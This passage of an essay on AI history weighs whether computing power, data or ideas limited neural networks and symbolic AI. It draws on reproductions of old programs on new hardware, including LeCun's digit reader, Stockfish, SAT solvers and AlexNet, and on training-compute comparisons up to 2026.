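In his 2012 course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, who had helped popularize backpropagation, gave the usual explanation for its decline. Researchers could not get good results from networks with several hidden layers, except convolutional ones. Meanwhile, they had a newer method, the support vector machine, which separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It worked better, took less skill to use, gave repeatable results and had a more impressive theory.

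Hinton thought this explanation described symptoms rather than causes. According to his course, the real reasons were that computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and deep networks were too small and started with badly chosen weights. In his 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he raised these estimates, calling the computers "millions of times too slow" and the datasets thousands of times too small. He added that researchers had used "the wrong type of non-linearity", meaning the sigmoid.

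The two lists differ partly because the course explains what went wrong in the 1990s, while the slides are about 1986. Between 1986 and about 1993, the machines available to researchers like Hinton became at least 100 times as fast, which accounts for much of the difference. The figures also depend on what the computers needed to run, and the networks Hinton had in mind grew between 2012 and 2015.

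The shortages of data and computing speed were connected. Training a network 1,000 times as large on 1,000 times as many examples takes a million times as much computation for each pass through the data. A laboratory with a huge labelled dataset in 1990 could not have done much with it, and one with a vastly faster computer would have run out of labelled examples.

Changing the other two items, the starting weights and the sigmoid, takes ideas but little computing power. Many networks now replace the sigmoid with rectified linear units, which pass on the sum they receive if it is positive and zero if it is not. Kunihiko Fukushima described such units in 1969. An active unit has a slope of 1, so with weights of 0.8 an error signal keeps about a tenth of its strength after ten layers, instead of the ten-millionth left by sigmoid units. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call it an "unexpected and pleasant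 surprise" that rectified linear units made deep networks easy to train.

In the early 1990s, a student with a workstation could have compared several kinds of unit in a small deep network in an afternoon. A network with ten layers of ten units has about 1,000 weights, and training it for a thousand passes through a thousand examples would have taken ten minutes. But problems that small rarely need ten layers, so the student would have had little reason to think the result important. Deep networks have an advantage mainly on large datasets, where a single comparison would have taken the same workstation months or years.

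### Testing the old method with more power

Schmidhuber emphasizes hardware most, under the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" His best evidence comes from his own laboratory, where in 2010 Dan Cireșan and his colleagues used graphics processors to train deep networks with plain backpropagation and set a new record on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Before then, many researchers believed that deep networks needed a preliminary stage of training without labels to give each layer sensible starting weights.

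An old method that people had written off worked once it had enough computing power, which is almost exactly what the hardware-first view predicts. But the task was easy, as LeCun's networks had been reading digits since the 1980s. The result shows that speed could make up for the difficulty of training a moderately deep network, but not that it could do so for a network with a hundred layers.

In a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert doubted that successes on small problems would carry over to large ones. Backpropagation is a form of hill climbing, so it can get stuck on a local peak, like the climber in Minsky's analogy. Hinton accepted part of this in his 2015 slides, which list poor stopping points and slow learning in networks with many layers among backpropagation's weaknesses. The doubts were reasonable in 1988, but only experiments on large networks could settle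 the matter, and few researchers had a machine that could run such experiments.

Schmidhuber objects to the common story that the original 1969 edition of *Perceptrons* ended neural network research until the 1980s. *Perceptrons* proved limits on networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, had been training networks with several layers since 1965, one layer at a time, and by 1971 had trained one with eight. If Schmidhuber is right, one reason American researchers neglected deep networks was that they did not know about this work, a reason separate from any lack of computing power or ideas.

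LeCun's explanation for the 1990s also includes a lack of shared software, which fits none of the three views. Researchers had to write their own software for training networks, and many institutions would not let them give it away. He and Léon Bottou began such a program in 1987, but it did not become freely available until 2002, when few people were interested in neural networks. LeCun's results were therefore hard to repeat, while a researcher could get a support vector machine working fairly quickly. He thinks that hardware and software tools also limit "the type of ideas that AI researchers will imagine". If so, the workstations of the 1990s partly shaped the decade's ideas, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the hardware from those of the ideas.

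Moravec did not favor neural networks either. In the 1998 discussion that Hanson opened, he wrote that learning methods "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much better for robots. He reasoned that the brain has to work with masses of very slow components, while a robot has a fast processor that can carry out long sequences of steps. Moravec argued hardest that computing power set the pace of AI, but he did not foresee which method would make the best use of it. His forecasts did not depend on knowing this, because he expected many researchers to find out by trying many things. But a laboratory that followed his advice on both hardware and methods in 1998 would have bought faster computers and used them to train something other than neural networks.

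## Could the right programs have run on the old machines?

McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level AI if people knew how to program them. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody has a human-level program small enough to try on a PDP-10. But researchers have tested narrower versions of the claim by running modern programs on old computers, or old programs on modern ones.

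### LeCun's digit reader, 33 years later

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun and his colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 16-by-16-pixel images. Training took three days on a Sun-4 workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. His account has since become a class exercise, Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*.

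LeCun's team had reported 102 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, and Karpathy's copy made 82. That difference means little, because the original pictures are probably lost and he had to shrink pictures from a later collection. He then added modern methods one at a time, without making the network any larger:

| Version | Passes through the examples | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
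| With a modern measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| And a modern rule for adjusting weights | 23 | 72 |
| And randomly shifted pictures | 60 | 43 |
| And dropout, with rectified linear units | 80 | 32 |

Shifting each picture by up to one pixel gives the network more variety to learn from. Dropout switches off a random quarter of the signals entering one layer at each step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its examples. Rectified linear units matter a great deal in deep networks but made little difference by themselves in this shallow one.

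The changes removed about 60% of the mistakes but nearly quadrupled the training time, so training on the Sun-4 would have taken almost 12 days. This is good evidence for the ideas-first view, since a 1989 laboratory could have built a much better digit reader with the computer it already owned. But Karpathy soon ran out of improvements that needed only modest extra computing. He also tried a miniature transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it did worse than LeCun's convolutional network at this size. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

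More examples helped too. With 50,000 training pictures instead of 7,291, the unimproved network made 54 mistakes and the improved one made 24. Karpathy considered the cost of labelling the extra pictures, but training on them also takes computing time. He trained the unimproved network for 100 passes through the larger set, or 5 million presentations. That is thirty times as many as in the original run, and would have taken the Sun-4 about three months.

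### A year at one MIPS

A 1-MIPS computer executes about 3 × 10¹³ instructions in a year. LeCun's network needs about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps to read one digit, and roughly three times as many when it is also learning. The 1989 training run presented 167,693 digits, so it took

64,000 × 3 × 167,693 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ steps.

A 1-MIPS machine would finish in nine hours if each step took one instruction, but a real program also has to fetch and store the numbers. At the speed a VAX reached when training NETtalk, the run would take between four and five days. The actual run took three days on a 10-MIPS Sun-4. That is 2.6 × 10¹² instructions, which would take a 1-MIPS machine a month.

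Even by the slowest of these estimates, someone with a KL-10 to themselves in 1975 could have trained the network in under three weeks. The pictures would not have fitted into a PDP-10 program's address space, but the program could have read them from disk, because training uses one picture at a time. Computing power therefore did not rule out a useful digit reader in the 1970s.

The budget does rule out training even a tiny language model. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training a model with 15 million weights on 110 million tokens therefore takes about 10¹⁶ operations, or about 300 years at a million operations a second.

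The fastest machines of the 1980s could have done it. At Moravec's figure of 824 MIPS, a Cray-2 would have taken about five months. The GF11, at the speed it reached on NETtalk, would have taken about a month. A laboratory with such a machine would also have had to know the design, collect the text and keep the hardware working.

### Language models on old computers

Hobbyists have run small, already trained language models on computers from the 1990s. Yeo (2025) ran models that write simple children's stories under DOS, the operating system of early personal computers. A model with 260,000 weights produced about two tokens a second on a 66-MHz 486 and 15 on a Pentium laptop from 1996. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* reports 39 tokens a second for the same model on a Pentium II, and about one a second for a model with 15 million weights. For a model with a billion weights, EXO Labs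 estimated 0.0093 tokens a second, or nearly two minutes per token, but did not run the whole model.

A 66-MHz 486 runs at very roughly 46 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS computer would need over 20 seconds per token for the smallest model, and more than an hour for a 200-token short story. Memory would be a tighter limit. At one weight per word, the model's 260,000 weights would leave only about 2,000 of a PDP-10 program's 262,144 words for everything else. A researcher in 1975 could perhaps have fit the model in memory by storing the weights less precisely, but somebody would first have had to train it, and all these models were trained on modern computers.

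The hobbyist dbrll trained a transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer much smaller than the PDP-10. *ATTN/11* describes the network, which had 1,216 weights and learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits. Hackaday covered the project in *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (March 2026). Training the first version would have taken about six and a half hours. Choosing a separate learning rate for each layer cut the estimate to two and a half hours. Rewriting the program in the machine's own instructions, with whole-number arithmetic and tables in place of slow calculations, cut the time to five and a half minutes.

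That is a seventyfold gain from better programming on the same computer. But in 1976 the result would have impressed nobody, because an ordinary program can reverse eight digits in a few instructions. People value transformers for what large ones do with large amounts of text, and nobody could have inferred that from seeing one reverse digits.

### Modern chess programs on old processors

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, tested how well Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the 2010s, would play on slower computers, which it simulated by limiting how many positions the program could examine. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS. An ordinary 486 desktop from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS, while Deep Blue had needed the equivalent of millions of MIPS.

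The author did not run Stockfish on a real 486, and said in a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang* that the test used a gigabyte of memory, which was "almost unheard of" on such machines. In 2021 the same author repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* using speeds measured on old processors, which moved the estimate to a good desktop computer of 1997. Ordinary desktop programs reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so better programming was worth about nine years of hardware.

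The second post also gives Stockfish's rating for different amounts of search:

| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 8,500 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Deep Blue examined about 40 billion positions per move, and Stockfish reached a similar standard while examining several hundred thousand times fewer. This is a far larger improvement than quiescence search or alpha-beta pruning provided in the earlier comparisons.

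These figures also suggest that a 1-MIPS computer could have run Stockfish at a rating of about 2350, which is master level. At Moravec's estimate of 16,000 instructions per position, it would examine about 12,500 positions in the 200 seconds that Deep Blue took over a move. If so, the KL-10 of 1975 could have played like a master several years before Belle did it with special hardware. The first post's figures would put a 1-MIPS machine much lower, below 1900. The author warned that matching search speeds to old computers could be wrong by "a factor of a few", and near the bottom of the table each halving of speed lowers the rating by 200 to 335 points. So chess may be an example of what McCarthy had in mind, but the evidence is much better for the desktops of the mid-1990s than for the mainframes of the 1970s.

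The best program also depends on the machine. Chess programs that use neural networks can beat conventional ones on modern hardware. But according to the 2020 post, one of them needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to play equally well on a 200-MHz Pentium.

Running an old program on a new computer does not always show how much programs have improved. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the same author had Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, play a modern Stockfish 1,000 times. Rebel lost every game, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. A comparison of two versions of Stockfish was more informative. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version, while good desktop processors had become only 8 times as fast. The author attributed 50% to 70% of the improvement to better programs, though all the games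 were very short.

### A swap experiment in logic

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old SAT solvers on new computers and new solvers on old computers. SAT is a central problem in symbolic AI. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make each variable true or false so that the whole formula is true. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

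DPLL, the dominant method until the late 1990s, guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Its successor, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), also works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a rule to the formula that forbids that combination, so the solver never repeats the mistake elsewhere in the search.

Fichte and colleagues gave each solver 15 minutes on each of 200 problems. The old computer was a 467-MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a server from 2019.

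| Solver | Year | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers averaged 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

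The averages also show that the two kinds of progress depended on each other. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems. New software alone added 41 and new hardware alone added 27, but the two together added 138, about twice the sum. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the progress belongs to each.

To isolate the main idea, an additional test compared a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the same plain style. The DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress did not help it. The CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to limit the benefit of faster machines, as it did for DPLL, but a better method changed the outcome. DPLL also benefited from the new computer when another program simplified the formulas first,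 rising from 4 problems to 45.

The 1999 computer was hundreds of times as fast as the 1-MIPS machines that McCarthy had defended, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about the 1970s. MapleSat was the fastest solver on the new computer but the weakest of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it too closely to modern hardware.

### Integer programming

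Airlines, factories and power companies use linear programming to find the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints, such as how many crews are available. In integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft to send. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2017) concluded that current software on a 1991 computer would outperform 1991 software on a current computer by a factor of about 300. He estimated that software alone had become 1.3 million times faster since 1991. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) gives an updated figure of 3.5 million for 1990 to 2019.

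Bixby had a commercial interest in this result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that he designed the benchmark while running a company that sells such software, and that the figure probably depends on how long he let each program run. The paper attributes a gain of about 1,500 times to Moore's law over the benchmark's 21 years.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) made a broader comparison, using the best of several companies' programs from each period. For problems that both generations could solve, hardware had become about 20 times faster, and software about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for integer programming. But even on a modern computer, the old programs could not solve 149 of 240 standard integer problems within a day, while the new ones typically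 took under two minutes.

How to count those 149 problems is a choice. Koch and colleagues showed that the software gain on the 240 problems could range from 37 to 8,125 times, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failure. Factors in the millions are therefore not very meaningful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and software since the early 2000s at between a thousand and a million times.

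A small example from Bixby's slides shows why a faster computer sometimes cannot help. Suppose a program must find integers *x* and *y* that make *x* + *y* as large as possible while keeping 2*x* + 2*y* at or below 1. The standard method, branch and bound, first ignores the integer requirement and finds that the sum can reach 0.5, for example with *x* at 0.5 and *y* at 0. It then splits the problem into two cases, *x* at most 0 and *x* at least 1. In each case it can adjust *y* to get 0.5 again, so it keeps splitting the problem forever. A program that first divides the constraint by 2 finds that *x* + *y* is at most 0.5. The sum of two integers is an integer, so the maximum is 0.

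### Running a program and discovering it

The main difficulty in interpreting all these tests is that people found and tuned the modern programs with modern computers, so a program may fit on an old machine even though nobody could have discovered it using one.

Suppose a researcher had needed to try a hundred variations of LeCun's network to find Karpathy's improvements. At 90 seconds each, the trials would take two and a half hours on a laptop. At three days each, they would take ten months on a Sun-4, and at a month each, over eight years on a 1-MIPS machine. Karpathy could skip most of this search because he already knew which methods other researchers had found useful, often on much larger networks.

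Stockfish's developers depend on computing power even more. According to a comment on *A closer look at chess scalings*, they test changes by playing thousands of fast games. A thousand one-minute games take about 17 hours on a desktop computer of 2020. A 75-MHz Pentium from 1995 examined about 1/1,250 as many positions a second, so the same test would have taken over two years. Developers in 1995 could have played games with shallower searches, but that would have meant tuning a different kind of search. The PDP-11 transformer also depended on later technology, since dbrll worked out its arithmetic with a modern programming system and some help from AI tools.

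Some methods also show their value only at a scale that old machines could not reach. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress in language-model algorithms between 2017 and 2023 to two such methods.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation developers had used to find 36 methods for training two recent language models. They could still have found about half of these methods if nobody could use more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That limit is low by today's standards, so many useful ideas now take relatively little computation to find. But training GPT-2 took on the order of 10²¹ operations, which would take about 30 million years at 1 MIPS. Automated searches can also require a lot of computation. In *Discovered, Not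 Designed* (2026), one complete search for better ways to train language models took thousands of hours of graphics-processor time.

Discovery does not always depend on fast computers, however. In integer programming, mathematicians had known since the 1950s how to add constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. They published many more such methods, called cutting planes, in the 1970s and 1980s. Yet Bixby reports that commercial programs went on using plain branch and bound until 1998, when the developers of the leading one worked through what he calls the "theoretical backlog". The new version was almost ten times as fast as the one before. The ideas had been in print for up to forty years, but nobody had put them into a working program and tried them together on real problems.

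## What changed when deep learning succeeded

Between 2006 and 2012, neural networks with many layers went from a minority interest to the leading method for recognizing speech and images. Training such networks became known as deep learning. During this period researchers adopted new training methods, much faster processors and far larger collections of examples, often in the same project. The best evidence about what the field had lacked comes from the few cases where they changed only one of these.

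### Pre-training, layer by layer

The revival was partly deliberate. LeCun recalls that around 2003 he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal began a series of projects, workshops and summer schools to get machine-learning researchers interested in neural networks again. By 2007 they had won over enough people, mainly through layer-by-layer pre-training, a method from 2006.

*Deep Learning for AI* describes the procedure. The first layer learns to encode unlabelled pictures well enough for a program to reconstruct them from the encoding. Each later layer learns to encode the outputs of the layer below it in the same way. After that, the program uses labelled examples and backpropagation to adjust the whole network. Each layer learns separately at first, so the error signal does not have to travel through many layers while the weights are still random. The method also gets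 most of its information from unlabelled pictures, which are easy to collect.

Schmidhuber dates the first deep learning by pre-training to his own work of April 1991. By his rule that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, it became about a thousand times cheaper before the method became popular. He has an interest in the earlier date, but if he is right, the idea was not enough by itself. That would weaken the discovery of pre-training as evidence for the ideas-first view, even if deep networks could not have worked without it.

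### Graphics processors

A graphics processor draws the pictures in a video game. It contains hundreds of small processors that do similar arithmetic for many parts of the screen at once. That design also suits training neural networks, as Warp and the GF11 had shown in the 1980s. Graphics processors made this kind of parallel hardware available to anyone with a gaming computer.

Graphics processors were at first hard to use for anything but graphics. Until 2007 programmers had to translate every calculation into drawing operations, and the few who trained networks this way gained only modest speed. Then the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write ordinary programs for its processors. By 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford had used graphics processors to pre-train deep networks, and another group had trained convolutional networks about 100 times as fast as on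 a conventional processor.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, intended CUDA for scientific work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not AI, and downloads fell for three years after 2009, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. People who played video games created much of the mass market that made computing cheap enough for AI. Moravec had expected in 1976 that the makers of cars and washing machines would create it.

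In 2009 two graduate students used Nvidia's processors to train a network that slightly beat the best previous results on a standard test of recognizing speech sounds. By 2012 Google was using a descendant of the network for voice search on Android phones. But the students had used pre-training as well as faster hardware, so their success does not show which mattered more.

### An old algorithm on a new machine

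The digit-reading record that Schmidhuber's laboratory set a year later came closest to a controlled test. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks trained by ordinary backpropagation really fail or "just need more training time." They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained their networks without pre-training or convolutional filters and adjusted the weights after every picture. A single graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor.

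| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Mistakes on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 49 |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 46 |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 41 |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 35 |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 44 |

The previous record was 39 mistakes, by a convolutional network with pre-training, and an earlier plain network with one hidden layer had made 70. A lead of four digits in 10,000 could be luck, but it matters more that a plain network had at least matched the elaborate methods researchers had been developing for a decade. The next year, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) combined several such networks and reduced the number of mistakes to 31.

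Without the graphics card, the best network would have needed about six months of training. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the processors of the 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so training it then would have taken ten years or more. The popular form of the algorithm was already a quarter of a century old, and faster hardware turned it from an impractical method into the best one available. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected the best future methods to combine both.

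The machines of the 1980s complicate this conclusion. The graphics card trained up to 5 billion connections a second, 500,000 times as many as a Sun-3 but less than six times as many as the GF11 of 1989. If we take those speeds at face value, the GF11 could have done the same amount of training in two to four weeks, although it would have had to adjust the weights far less often, and more than a third of its processors did not work. Over those twenty years, the fastest available speed grew much less than the number of people who had access to such speeds.

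Discouragement also played a part. The network with two hidden layers was clearly better than the old one with a single hidden layer, and an ordinary desktop computer of 2010 could have trained it in about a month without a graphics card. Cireşan and colleagues found no published report of anyone trying this, and one reason they gave was that deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones.

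### Knowledge and settings in the digit experiment

The experiment also depended on having far more than 60,000 examples. Before each pass, the program distorted every training picture in a new way, rotating and stretching the digits and adding wobbles that imitate the uncontrolled movements of hand muscles, so the same picture hardly ever appeared twice. Training a network took more than 10¹⁵ weight changes, which implies over 80 million pictures for the largest one.

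This is partly a case of computing power replacing data, but the distortions also relied on human knowledge, such as the fact that a slightly tilted 7 is still a 7. Cireşan and colleagues allowed 1s and 7s only half as much rotation as the other digits because the two look alike. The best of these distortions had been in use since 2003. Such distortions are easy to invent for digits, but no simple distortion will turn a picture of a spaniel into one of a poodle, so a program that recognizes dogs needs real photographs of many dogs.

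Nor were the networks quite as old-fashioned as they sound. In place of the sigmoid, whose slope is at most 0.25, Cireşan and colleagues used a curve from a 1998 paper by LeCun and others, with a slope of up to 1.14. They chose the starting weights at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so a typical weight was about 0.029. In their nine-layer network, a hidden unit usually collects error signals from 1,000 units in the next layer. Some are positive and some negative, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. At the start of training, each layer therefore multiplies the signal by up to about

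√1000 × 0.029 × 1.14 ≈ 1.

The signal keeps most of its strength as it travels back to the first hidden layer. With sigmoids and the same starting weights, each layer would have cut the signal to less than a quarter of its strength, shrinking it by a factor of more than 100,000 by the time it reached that layer. Choosing the better activation function took almost no computing power, so the experiment does not show that faster computers would have made the networks of 1986 work without changes to their design.

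Reading digits was also an easy task. The network with nine hidden layers did worse than the one with five, possibly because it had fewer weights, but these results are not evidence that plain backpropagation could have made good use of thirty or fifty layers.

The approach worked on harder pictures once the group combined it with convolutional filters. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported the best published results on two collections of object images, again with simple backpropagation on graphics processors. Their network still misclassified 19.5% of the images in one collection, CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of things. Later that year, according to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a group of their networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest and did better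 than people.

### Rectified units, dropout and very deep networks

Meanwhile, other researchers found ways to train deep networks with less computation. Rectified linear units made training less sensitive to the starting weights, and dropout made large networks less likely to memorize their training examples. LeCun says these two methods made it possible to train networks of about a dozen layers using only backpropagation and labelled examples.

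Pre-training had gone from apparently essential to optional within about six years. Cireşan and colleagues replaced it with more computing speed and more pictures, and others replaced it with better units. Since two such different substitutes worked, the lack of pre-training was probably not what had held the field back. But pre-training did persuade people to try deep networks again, which is why *Deep Learning for AI* calls its effect on training "historically important". It also proved useful for learning from huge amounts of unlabelled data before a network sees any labels, which today's language models depend on.

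New methods mattered most for networks with dozens of layers. The most common version of ResNet, a popular design for computer vision, has 50. It uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The layer then only has to learn a correction, and the error signal can pass back through the addition at full strength, whatever the layer's weights are. Faster processors could not have replaced this method, because speed does little to stop the error signal from fading. The principle was already old, however, and Schmidhuber traces it to his laboratory's 1991 work on networks with feedback, where it led to LSTM.

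### ImageNet and the network of 2012

Most computer-vision researchers took up neural networks only after a contest in 2012, which required a large collection of labelled photographs. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began assembling one, ImageNet, in 2007. Her previous collection had 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and she had labelled it herself over a few months. For ImageNet, she took about 22,000 names of countable things from a database of English words and used Google's image search to find pictures of each.

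Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that a team of undergraduates would need more than 18 years to check the pictures, so they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people around the world do small tasks for pay, and finished in two years. Understanding AI reports that three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures. If each look took five seconds, the job took about 29 person-years, roughly a seventieth of what Cyc has taken. The knowledge-first view was right that somebody had to supply a great deal of knowledge, but labelling a photograph takes seconds and no special skill, while writing a rule for Cyc took trained staff several minutes.

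In 2010 Li started a yearly contest with a smaller version of ImageNet, which had 1,000 categories and well over a million pictures. The labelled pictures alone did not produce the breakthrough. The winners of the first two contests used support vector machines instead of neural networks. The 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing work, the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result, and Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

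In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. It reduced the error rate from about 25% to 16%, where an error meant that the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, which was only one more layer but a thousand times as many weights as a network LeCun had described in 1998. It also used rectified units and dropout. Training took between five and six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards.

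If the two cards together averaged a trillion operations a second, the training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A 1990s research workstation, which LeCun put at 10 million FLOPS, would have needed about 1,500 years. Even the GF11, at the speed it reached on NETtalk, would have needed four years. So researchers in the 1990s could not have trained this network, whatever they knew about rectified units.

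Earlier researchers would also have lacked enough pictures. AlexNet would have had more than 6,000 weights for every picture in Li's earlier collection, and could have memorized them. It had fewer than 50 for every picture in the contest version of ImageNet. Distorting the pictures, as Cireşan did, could have helped only a limited amount, because it creates no new objects. For recognizing objects in photographs, the field had lacked both computing power and data.

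LeCun gives four causes for the revival: better methods, larger datasets with many categories, cheap graphics processors that could do about a trillion operations a second, and free software libraries. He credits the first three with the record-breaking results and the libraries with letting other people repeat them. Shared software mattered in his own field, computer vision, where researchers had largely ignored convolutional networks before 2012 even though the networks had already set records in finding pedestrians and labelling the parts of an image. Within two years of Krizhevsky's team publishing its program, almost everyone in the field was using such networks, and LeCun concluded that good results are "essential but not sufficient".

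He does not rank the four causes, but comparing individual cases allows a partial ranking. Faster computers were nearly enough for digit recognition, where people could manufacture training examples. For photographs, researchers also needed the ImageNet dataset. Training networks with dozens of layers required residual connections or something similar. Every major success of the period used computers faster than those of the 1990s.

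### Moravec's factory supercomputers

In 1998 Moravec suggested that robots might be trained at the factory, where "supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of a robot's own computer would process large sets of examples. The manufacturer would then copy the results into the robots. AI companies now train their models in this way, using far larger computers than they need to answer one user's question.

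His thousandfold estimate was much too low for today's largest models. He estimated that a humanlike robot's computer would run at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, so his factory computer would run at 10¹⁷. The table counts each arithmetic operation as one instruction. The figures for OpenAI's GPT models come from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI.

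| Model | Year | Operations in training | Time on Moravec's factory computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3 minutes |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 14 hours |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 10 months |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10²⁷ | About 300 years |

A factory computer of the size Moravec imagined would have been adequate until about 2022. Training GPT-6 Astra within a year takes about 300,000 times the computing power of his humanlike robot, even if the machines run constantly. Companies have built computers with even more power. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35 billion. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so at peak the data centre equals about 7 million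 of Moravec's humanlike robots. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 was the largest data centre in the world by November 2026.

Moravec also misjudged what people would pay. In 1998 he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer "to develop one ersatz-human" when real people were so much cheaper, and he expected AI research to wait until computing became affordable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million. Such spending can make sense, as Moravec's own remarks about copying suggest, because a trained program can serve millions of customers at once and its owner can divide the cost of training among them.

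Moravec blamed a lack of money for the freeze at 1 MIPS, and spending also accounts for much of the growth in training computation since 2012. GPT-6 Astra took about 2 billion times as much computation to train as AlexNet. Computing power that doubled every year, as Moravec in 1998 thought it was doing, would have grown only about 16,000-fold in those fourteen years. The rest had to come from larger budgets, longer training runs and chips designed for AI.

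The same figures raise a problem for Moravec's estimate of the computing power that intelligence requires. A brain that does 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 6 × 10²² in its first twenty years. Training GPT-6 Astra took roughly 16,000 times as many. Moravec may have set the brain's power too low, or evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. Otherwise present methods learn far less from each operation than a brain does, and McCarthy would have had some reason to say that the best ideas are still missing.

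## The bitter lesson and the objections to it

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The program TD-Gammon used one of his methods to learn backgammon. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods which can use ever more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

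In his explanation, researchers usually treat their computing power as fixed over the few years a project lasts. The main way left to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but computing soon gets so much cheaper that a simpler program can overtake the elaborate one. Suppose hand-written knowledge improves a program as much as a computer ten times as fast would. If power doubles every 18 months, as Moravec estimated for the 1980s, the simpler program catches up in five years.

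The elaborate program can run on the new computer too, so it wouldn't obviously lose its lead. Sutton answered that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Researchers also have limited time, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in.

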